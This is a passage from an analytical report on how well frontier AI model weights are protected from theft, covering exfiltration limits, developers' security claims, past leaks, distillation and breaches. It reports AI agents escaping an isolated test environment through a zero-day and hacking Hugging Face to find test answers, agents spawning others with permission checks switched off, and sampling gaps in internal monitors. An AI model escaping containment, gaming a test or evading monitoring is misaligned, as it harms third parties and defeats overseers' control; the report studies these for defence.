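The 20-year figure applies only if the thief needs every bit of the file, which he probably doesn't. RAND observed that models can work decently with their weights stored at much lower precision, and that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities in some designs. It therefore advised operators to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller, and preferably smaller still. Under the 5 percent cap, tenfold compression reduces the 20 years to two. If the estimates by Brown and colleagues hold for frontier models, sixteenfold compression would reduce it to 15 months and hundredfold to about ten weeks. A cap that seemed to give defenders plenty of time in 2024 may need to be many times tighter.

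A limit on how much data can leave the data center is hard to tighten if the model has many users. Someone who gets ten pages of text a day from a model receives about 11 megabytes a year, so an allowance of 100 gigabytes would cover roughly 9,000 such people for a year. Operators could compress the text, or divide the service among many separately protected groups of machines, each with its own allowance. But a popular chatbot has many millions of users, and images, speech and video take up much more room than text.

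This helps explain why the experts RAND consulted argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would barely affect legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both may be right about different models. A strict cap looks practical for an unreleased model that a few hundred researchers use, but much less so for one that serves the public. RAND acknowledged that the approach may stop working if much smaller models gain abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

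Cutting the connection altogether is the extreme form of the same idea, but it is hard to do completely. Many secret government networks automatically test whether they are isolated from the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

### Ways around the limits

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying a model out of the building on a portable drive. Such a drive can hold 2 terabytes, and walking out with it moves the model faster than most network connections could. Attackers have also broken into a data facility in Chicago, where they overpowered the guard and stole server equipment in the fourth break-in in two years. If the weights on a stolen drive are encrypted, the burglar also needs the key, so a simple burglary is less dangerous than help from an insider who can make an unencrypted copy.

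Operators can limit what insiders are able to copy. One RAND proposal would let approved researchers run any code they like on the weights, but cap each researcher's output at, for example, 1 gigabyte a month. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal an uncompressed 2-terabyte model would need about 167 years. The cap works only if there is no easier way to get the weights. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work, give users full access to the weights. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

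Some people also need permission to move the entire file, since a company that opens a new data center has to send its models there. For its security level 3, RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make full copies, and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. Without such a rule, an insider could disguise a theft as routine work. Anyone who can tap the line could also steal the weights during a legitimate transfer if the operator hasn't encrypted them.

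Every copy of a model's weights needs the same protection. A developer may keep copies for training, research, internal use and its public service, and may install the model on a customer's own premises. It may also have backups, intermediate versions left over from training, and a copy that a researcher made for an afternoon's work and forgot to delete. Thieves have exploited similar oversights elsewhere. Uber kept backups of user data in a less secure system, where attackers found them. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop that held personal records of 17.5 million people. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy of a frontier model on an ordinary server can take it as fast as that server's connection allows, even if data can leave the main site only slowly.

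No practical limit on traffic would stop an intruder who uses the model on the owner's machines, because the intruder takes away only the answers. An allowance of 100 gigabytes a year is enough for more than 30 million pages of them. Intruders have already hijacked AI systems for other purposes. RAND describes attacks in which hackers exploited flaws in Ray, a program that many leading AI companies use to run their models. The hackers compromised models and stole computing power to generate cryptocurrency.

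Stopping this kind of misuse depends on controlling who can query the model and detecting unauthorized queries. RAND recommends that users have no way to access sufficiently capable models that bypasses the normal monitoring. This is hard for a developer that also keeps versions for testing that lack the usual safeguards.

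## How well are the facilities protected now?

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's security scale meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. If the report is right, they can probably keep out most thieves, but not the intelligence services most capable of stealing a model.

The rating rests on limited evidence. According to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah, the Financial Times attributed it to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. The press accounts don't identify who made the assessments, when they made them or which sites they inspected. The choice of sites matters because a company can guard its research machines well but a rented cluster badly, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

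Two former American officials criticized the companies' security on the record in the Financial Times article *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta). Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' security practices, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". That would be well below what they need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, who has run the National Security Agency's intelligence operations and served as a deputy national security adviser, said both developers could do much more and should "frankly be required" to. Her comment did not include an independent estimate of their security level.

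Neither company disputed the rating in the replies the press reported. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem called for cooperation between companies and governments. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of the story, Anthropic also accepted that it must invest more to counter advanced threats from states. OpenAI replied that the security of its models was a core priority and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI, but this could be true at almost any level on the scale.

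### What Anthropic's own reports concede

Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models, which are better evidence than anonymous sources. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. The company's most capable models at the time had a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which covers both misuse by customers and theft of weights. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is different from RAND's SL3.

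Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 should make theft difficult for most attackers, and listed those it is not meant to stop. The table matches these attackers to RAND's classes, but only approximately, because the two organisations group them differently.

| Attacker | Nearest RAND class | Is ASL-3 meant to stop the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists and ordinary criminals | OC1 to OC3 | Yes |
| Organised cybercrime and corporate espionage | OC3 | Yes, in most cases |
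| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | OC3 | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | OC3 | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | Between OC3 and OC4 | No |
| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | OC4 and OC5 | No |

In the fourth row, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This is broader than the phrase suggests, since an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify without any skill at espionage.

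A company that leaves its best-placed insiders out of scope is not claiming to meet SL3 in full. This supports Rosen's judgement without relying on anonymous sources. Controls built against other attackers may still stop such an insider, however.

Anthropic listed ten of these controls in February:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- approval by a second employee for access to weights
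- a ban on unapproved software on staff devices
- physical security keys for logging in
- access only from devices that Anthropic manages and has approved
- blocks on saving weights to storage outside the protected area
- hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of more and less sensitive networks
- central monitoring with automatic alerts
- refusal of sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials

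This is a serious list, and several items address the routes thieves have used elsewhere. A stolen password should be of little use on an unapproved laptop in another country. The list is less helpful for judging whether a patient state operation would succeed. Anthropic gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data, so a reader can't tell whether copying a two-terabyte model would take a day or twenty years. The rule about a second employee also looks less strict than the approval process RAND proposed for full copies at SL3, but Anthropic withheld part of that entry from the public version, so the real rule may be stricter or have exceptions.

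In its second report, in August 2026, Anthropic still said that it had not achieved protection against states and sophisticated insiders, and that no other frontier developer had either. The ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the appendix again lists ten controls, and that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In February, only the entry on second approvals had a note about redacted text. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses by August, or it may have become more thorough about recording them.

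The August report also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get worse. New computing sites keep coming into service at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences, so they attract more capable thieves. Finally, Anthropic is checking its customers more carefully and making its models harder to copy by distillation. As lawful or semi-lawful ways of getting at the models' abilities become more difficult, some of the most determined actors could turn to stealing the weights.

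In February, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi (2026), by August the company had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was far ahead of Opus 4.6, but it still protected its weights at ASL-3. Anthropic may well have strengthened individual controls within that tier, but it had undertaken to stop the same kinds of attacker as before, even though the weights were now more valuable to steal.

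In February, Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as very low. It later raised the rating to low because of a lapse in its misuse filters. The rating concerns individuals and small groups with limited resources, who Anthropic argued would find it very hard to steal the weights. Anthropic also considered a thief who makes a copy without safeguards widely available. It judged this unlikely because the theft would be hard and because Anthropic would have to remain unaware of the copy or fail to get it shut down. The low rating is therefore compatible with a state being able to steal the model, but it depends on the state keeping the model to itself or on Anthropic finding out in time if it doesn't.

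### Would the company notice?

Detecting an intrusion in time depends on monitoring, and the August report describes in unusual detail how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its own models. The system is mainly meant to catch misbehaving AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), but it could also give some warning of an intruder running a model on the company's machines.

Monitoring of internal traffic is uneven. One automated monitor checks all the output of agents on the most common internal coding tools, at least where the model reasons at length before it answers. Another checks both requests and answers for a quarter of the potentially consequential actions on those tools, but for only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If that 0.2 percent is chosen at random, an intruder who sends 100 requests through that channel has about an 18 percent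 chance of having at least one checked, and one who sends 1,000 has about an 86 percent chance. The monitor may also miss signs of theft in a request it checks. Filters discard most of the alarms, and staff review about 50 cases a week by hand.

These numbers show that a company can record a great deal and examine little of it. They don't measure Anthropic's chance of catching a spy, because its separate security monitoring may detect a strange device or login first.

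The August report also describes an incident on a cluster with what Anthropic called very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task there. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The damage alerted people. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to ai.rud.is, the company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters.

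Nobody was trying to steal anything. The company learned of the activity because it was destructive, which is worrying because someone could steal weights without damaging anything.

### What the developers have promised

The companies' safety policies set out what protection a dangerous model should have, but they are mostly statements of aims and have been changing quickly.

In 2025, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Earlier versions listed required controls for each tier of protection. In its February 2026 report, the company said it had dropped those lists because they were "overly rigid" but had kept the tiers. The version in force since July 8, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a published roadmap, regular risk reports, and recommendations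 for the whole industry.

The recommendation on theft is modest for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Developers should make a strong case that individuals and fairly small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. This will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control of outside applications and software updates. Anthropic said in February that it met this standard. The standard is meant to keep out the people thought most likely to use such a weapon, and a company can meet it without being able to stop a state.

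Anthropic has a more ambitious aim for models that could automate AI research. In April 2026, it announced that it had launched "moonshot" research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers in the world. This is promising, but launching research does not by itself make the current machines more secure.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security controls for a model that reaches the High level of danger. For a model that reached the Critical level, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls fit for that level. If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI now has a model that it rates Critical in cybersecurity, and its defences are not built to stop a leading state. OpenAI may guard that model better than its others, but the reported security rating covers the company as a whole,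 not that model separately.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels. It recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could substantially help a poorly resourced actor cause mass casualties, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI development, and SL4 for one that could automate it. The lower level for the first kind of model is easier to justify if poorly resourced people are the ones who would misuse it and states are the ones who would most want an automated researcher. But this ranking leaves out the possibility that a state steals the first kind of model and someone else ends up with it. The framework's recommendations also don't measure how well Google DeepMind's data centers were protected.

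### Who controls the building?

When a developer's models run on rented machines, its security promises cover only part of their protection. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company hires the technicians for its own data centers and decides who may enter them.

This arrangement led to a dispute on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that weights can be no safer than the companies that provide the computers. Anthropic's policy committed it to withstand corporate espionage. The post interpreted this, while admitting a little ambiguity, to include espionage teams at the companies that host Anthropic's weights. Such a team would have physical access to the machines that hold the decrypted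 weights. Anthropic seemed unlikely to withstand this, so the post concluded that the company was probably in breach of its policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied briefly, partly off the record. According to the post, he said that a May 14 policy change had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the policy covers. The post's best interpretation was that Anthropic counts employees of its computing providers as insiders, and executives there as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy no longer covers. This is an outsider's interpretation, not Anthropic's published position.

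The reply may settle whether Anthropic broke its promise, but it does so by narrowing the promise, which does not make the machines any safer. Under the definitions in the February report, ASL-3 does not seem meant to stop a technician at a cloud company who has persistent access to systems that process weights.

How much this matters depends on what such a technician could do. The model may run inside sealed hardware that receives its keys only when needed, in a building whose operator already guards against dishonest staff. A technician with access to a server would then still be several steps away from a usable copy of the weights. According to the post, a determined insider with long physical access can defeat almost any protection. RAND's 2024 warning that sealed AI chips did not resist physical attacks partly supports this, though newer chips may resist them better.

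Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google have good reason not to steal from Anthropic, because robbing a customer would put an enormous business at risk and expose them to prosecution. A theft is more likely to come from a single employee, or a small group of them, working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic has no direct say in how the cloud companies screen their employees.

Some copies are kept in much more secure places. Anthropic has supplied versions of Claude for American national security work through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users need a clearance and must work from an approved network. In February the most capable of these versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold on ordinary commercial platforms, so a thief who wanted that model's abilities did not need to attack the classified cloud.

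### A visit to a data center

The most alarming account of the buildings' security is *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by Jeremie and Edouard Harris that Gladstone AI published in April 2025. Gladstone advises the American government on the security implications of AI. The Harrises visited a large American technology company's data center with former special forces personnel who specialise in cyber-espionage, and interviewed national security officials and data center operators.

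They concluded that the leading AI data centers were vulnerable to theft and to cheap sabotage that could shut a facility down for months. They expected many of the sites then under construction to have the same weaknesses, some of which would be hard to fix once the buildings were finished.

The study also describes two attacks without naming the victims. In one, somebody attacked an AI data center of a leading American technology company and stole intellectual property. In the other, attackers targeted a particular component at a similar facility, and would have taken the whole site offline for months if they had succeeded.

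These stories are plausible and may come from people with first-hand knowledge, but without a company, a date or a method, nobody else can investigate them. "Intellectual property" might mean model weights, source code or building plans, and the consequences would differ greatly. A skilled team's visit to one facility can reveal real weaknesses there, but not how common they are, and the operator may have fixed them since. Gladstone AI also makes its money by advising on such dangers. The study is good evidence that experienced people found the security poor in 2025, but weaker evidence for its claim about AI data centers as a whole.

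### What outsiders cannot check

No frontier developer appears to have published an independent audit of its facilities against RAND's scale. The assessments behind the Financial Times report would come closest, but they are not public and cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, which owns its data centers and designs many of its own chips, might do better than either, and some smaller developers could do much worse. Anthropic says that nobody in the industry can stop the best attackers, which is probably right, but it has no obvious way to inspect its competitors.

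Companies do have their security examined in other ways. Anthropic says it has tried to align its program broadly with ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used information security frameworks. Auditors can check whether a company has suitable controls under these frameworks and follows them. Such audits are useful, but they don't test whether a hundred state hackers could get in if given a year.

Outside tests of AI developers also tend not to cover the protection of model weights. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, and the results were published. A similar adversarial test of how well the weights are protected would be much more informative than another list of controls.

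Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an external review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August report, as thezvi notes. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by a research organisation on AI governance, welcomed the reports for their transparency but said they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. This is an odd criticism of the developer that has disclosed the most. Critics draw much of their best evidence from Anthropic's own admissions, and they have less to criticise at companies that publish less.

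Some of the secrecy is justified, because a public list of weak points would help a thief decide where to start. That doesn't justify withholding the overall security level a company has reached, the date of the assessment or the name of the assessor.

Even a well-run public audit would have trouble judging security at the top of the scale, because the assessor would have to know the strongest attackers' secret methods before testing a building against them. Rosen argues that the companies need the government's classified threat assessments for the same reason. Officials with that knowledge could judge the defences far better than a commercial auditor, but they could probably tell the public very little about how they reached their verdict.

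## Has a frontier model been stolen, and what do past breaches show?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. The December 2026 Reuters story *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, carried by Daily Sabah, mentions no theft. Gladstone AI describes stolen "intellectual property" but names neither the company nor the files, so its account doesn't confirm a theft of weights.

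Some smaller models have been stolen. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and the weights of its image models soon spread over file-sharing networks. The theft had little effect on anyone but the company, because NovelAI had built the models on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

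### Leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a roughly 220-gigabyte download. Meta never publicly named the person, who was probably an approved researcher or got the files from one. The company asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. About a week after the leak, a programmer released software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

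Two US senators wrote to Meta about the risk of fraud and malware, but nobody has traced any serious harm to the leak. In July 2023, Meta let almost anyone download a better model, Llama 2, so the leak gave people who wanted to misuse the files a head start of less than five months.

A similar leak involved the French developer Mistral. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. People who tried it noticed that it resembled Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden feature that helps a developer recognise its own model. No harm is known to have followed.

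Neither leaker had to break into anything, and neither model was among the best of its time, so these cases are poor evidence of how hard it is to steal a model from a guarded data center. They do suggest that a developer can't recall leaked weights, since neither company got the copies back. They also show that a developer can lose control of its weights if even one outsider it trusts with a copy is careless.

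### Break-ins that did not reach the weights

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. According to the New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

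The company may have been right about the hacker, but nobody outside it could check. The intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year, even though journalists follow the company as closely as any in the world. The hacker took know-how rather than model weights. No public harm has come to light, but a competitor who learned something useful from those messages would have had no reason to mention it.

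Bengio and colleagues also point to a breach of Microsoft's email systems. In November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on many accounts and got in through an old test account. They had access for about seven weeks and read the mail of senior executives and security staff before Microsoft noticed them in January 2024. As far as anyone knows, they mainly wanted to find out what Microsoft knew about their own service. Microsoft, one of the largest operators of AI data centers, said at the time that it had no evidence they had reached its AI systems, though it later found that they had got into some of its source code.

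In the closest case so far to the theft of a dangerous model, a small group used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation in April 2026 but did not copy its weights. Anthropic had made this cybersecurity model available only to selected organisations. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group communicated through a private Discord channel and guessed the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced the program for its use. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group a way in. Fortune (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, adds that the group based its guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI.

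Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously since the release and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The company's wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the problem from the journalists. If so, the first people known to have bypassed the restrictions on one of the world's most closely held models were discovered because someone talked to the press.

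Since the group had no copy of the model, Anthropic could end its access as soon as it knew where to look.

Criminals also steal access to less restricted models, and some use it for attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters. They stole companies' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Anthropic's safeguards still applied to them but evidently did not stop them in time.

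### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. About a week later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work so it could measure the full extent of their abilities.

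The company described the test environment as highly isolated. The agents could install software packages, but only through an internal server that fetched and stored them. The agents found a zero-day (a previously unknown vulnerability) in that server's software, gained more privileges, moved through OpenAI's research systems and reached the open internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, and got into its servers with stolen credentials and further zero-days.

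The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) reports that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions, and that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese open-weight model for part of the investigation because the safeguards on commercial models usually block the questions such work requires. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

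No malicious person was behind this breach, and nobody has reported that any of OpenAI's weights left the company. It is relevant to theft because the isolation failed at the one opening that OpenAI had deliberately left. A human intruder in the same environment could have used the same flaw to reach the internet. The intruder would still have needed access to the weights, which a test environment need not contain, and would have had to send out terabytes rather than short commands. Cables with a built-in limit on outgoing data, as RAND suggested, would have slowed the intruder even after they got past the software.

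Attackers may not need the latest models to get results like those in this breach. In TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, a Reuters story, Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI security company Tolmo, says his company's agents already get similar results without them. Tolmo sells such agents, so he may overstate their abilities. But if he is right, small groups could already attempt intrusions, including against AI companies, that used to need a team of specialists, and strict control of the newest models would not stop them.

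### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation copies a model from its answers, without a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and published counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives a rough daily average, assuming that Alibaba and Moonshot continued for the full three months.

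| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

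Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, some twelve times the February figure. Part of the increase may be due to better detection.

The companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before it answers. Anthropic withholds the full text of these steps and gives the customer only a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and prompting Claude to turn the reference back into the full text. Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

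Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in portraying their progress as theft, but the American government has taken the same position. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, including five on Anthropic's September list, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of what they were doing (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies may have relied partly on data from American developers, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

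Better data center security would have prevented none of this, because the companies gained access as customers, using false names and sometimes stolen credit cards. But distillation requires access to query the model, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public.

Zhipu's campaign is one example of how such companies respond to obstacles. Its researchers tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's top model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has warned that blocking distillation could push determined actors towards stealing weights, but Zhipu found it easier to switch to a competitor's model.

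### The Shadow Brokers

No thief is known to have taken a dangerous frontier model, so the best evidence about what might follow such a theft comes from another kind of secret software. In August 2016, an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks. The group offered to auction more of them, but few people bid.

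On April 14, 2017, the group published its most damaging collection for free. It included EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to run code on a distant machine without any mistake by the machine's owner. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix on March 14, a month before the publication, reportedly after the NSA realised what it had lost and warned the company. Many organisations had not installed the fix when the attacks began.

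The first attack came on May 12, 28 days after the publication, when somebody released the WannaCry ransom program, which used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide losses range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. A British researcher limited the damage the same day by registering a web address that the program checked, which halted it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

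NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It spread beyond Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

These events match the argument about stolen models in several ways. The NSA is far better at security than any AI company claims to be, and it still lost some of its most valuable tools. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. Once the tools were public, North Korea and Russia used them recklessly, and neither needed the ability to steal them from the NSA.

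NotPetya also weakens the idea that states have too much to lose to cause a disaster, because even a generally cautious government can release something it can't control. The Russian officers behind the attack presumably meant to hurt Ukraine, not the Russian oil company that it also hit.

The comparison fails in other respects. EternalBlue was a small program that any hacker could download in seconds and run on an ordinary computer, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes and needs expensive chips. EternalBlue was also ready to use, while someone who steals a model has to work out what to do with it. But the thief may be able to use the model to find many new flaws, rather than exploit a single old one.

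Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and every computer with the fix was safe from it, but no update protects against every use of a stolen model. If the developer noticed the theft, it could use its own copy of the model to look for the software flaws the thief was likely to find, and warn the companies affected. This approach would work much better against software attacks than against biological weapons.

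It is also uncertain how much of the damage to blame on the stolen tools. NotPetya collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, so it could spread even to machines with Microsoft's fix. Russia would probably have attacked Ukraine's companies even without the stolen tools, with somewhat less effect. The $10 billion in damage is well above the financial threshold in California's law but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone directly.

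### What the silence proves

Thefts by states often take a long time to come to light, so the absence of a known theft of a frontier model is only weak reassurance. Intruders whom American officials later linked to China got into the Starwood hotels' reservation system in 2014, and Starwood's owner didn't find them until 2018. In 2019, the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese group had already been using some of the NSA's tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tools when the NSA used them in an attack.

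Similarly, a CIA employee copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and the agency didn't realise until WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. In an internal review later that year, the CIA could not determine whether he had taken 180 gigabytes or as much as 34 terabytes, a difference easily large enough to hold a frontier model. It also concluded that if he had given the tools to a hostile state and nobody had published them, it might still not have known.

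The absence of public reports is some evidence that no theft has occurred, and its strength depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has already copied a frontier model at 50 percent. If such a theft had only a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 44 percent. If the chance of it becoming public was 80 percent, the estimate should fall to about 17 percent. The 50 percent starting figure is arbitrary, but the lower chance of discovery seems closer to the truth for well-run state operations, so the absence of reports should lower the estimate only a little.

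Most of the record also comes from a time when models were less dangerous. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI first placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity that September. Theft by a state can take years to discover, so a few months without reports of one is very weak evidence that no such model has been stolen. Nobody is known to have stolen the earlier models, but their theft would probably not have caused a catastrophe.

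The distillation campaigns are a better reason to doubt that weights have already spread widely. If Alibaba had a copy of Claude's weights, it would have had little need for 151 million exchanges through fake accounts, which risked public exposure. This is fairly strong evidence that the largest Chinese AI companies didn't have the weights of the models they were copying. It is weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence agencies didn't have them, because they might use a stolen model without telling any company.

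The lack of public reports of a stolen frontier model is also stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by intelligence services. A criminal who wants to sell a model has to advertise it, and anyone who publishes one attracts attention at once, as the LLaMA and Mistral leaks did. A model that many people can use is hard to hide, because some of them will recognise its answers. A stolen frontier model is therefore unlikely to be circulating among criminals or terrorists already, but it is quite possible that an intelligence service has one and is using it secretly.

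## What would a thief gain that is not already available?

Someone who wants to use a powerful AI model can legally pay a developer for access or download an open-weight model for free. So a theft makes a catastrophe more likely only if the stolen model can do things that the models already available can't, or gives the thief the same abilities sooner or with fewer restrictions.

### A stolen model and its lawful alternatives

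The table compares the three options for someone who wants to do harm. The prices come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of AI models' hacking skills by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each price is for 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed a model for one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack.

| | Paid account | Open-weight model | Stolen frontier model |
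|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The best models on general sale; only approved customers get the strongest hacking models | Roughly that of closed models three to seven months older | That of the best model the thief can reach, possibly an unreleased one |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters and account checks | Trained refusals, often easy to remove | Trained refusals at most, probably also removable |
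| Monitoring | By the developer | None on the user's own machines | None on the thief's own machines |
| Chance of being cut off | High if the developer notices the misuse, though the user can try again under another name | None after the download | Very low once the thief has a copy |
| Cost | About $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $46 for GLM-5.2, $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro | The break-in, plus chips and people to run the model |

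A stolen model differs from an open-weight one mainly in ability, since neither has reliable safeguards and nobody can withdraw either. A paying customer may be using the same model as the thief, so the main difference there is that the developer can't control how the thief uses it. The thief gains most from a model that its developer would never have sold him access to, because neither an open-weight model nor a paid account would give him similar abilities.

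Criminals have little reason to steal a slightly better model from a data center for ordinary crime, because they can already get a good one for free. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own restrictions.

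### Why the safeguards do not survive

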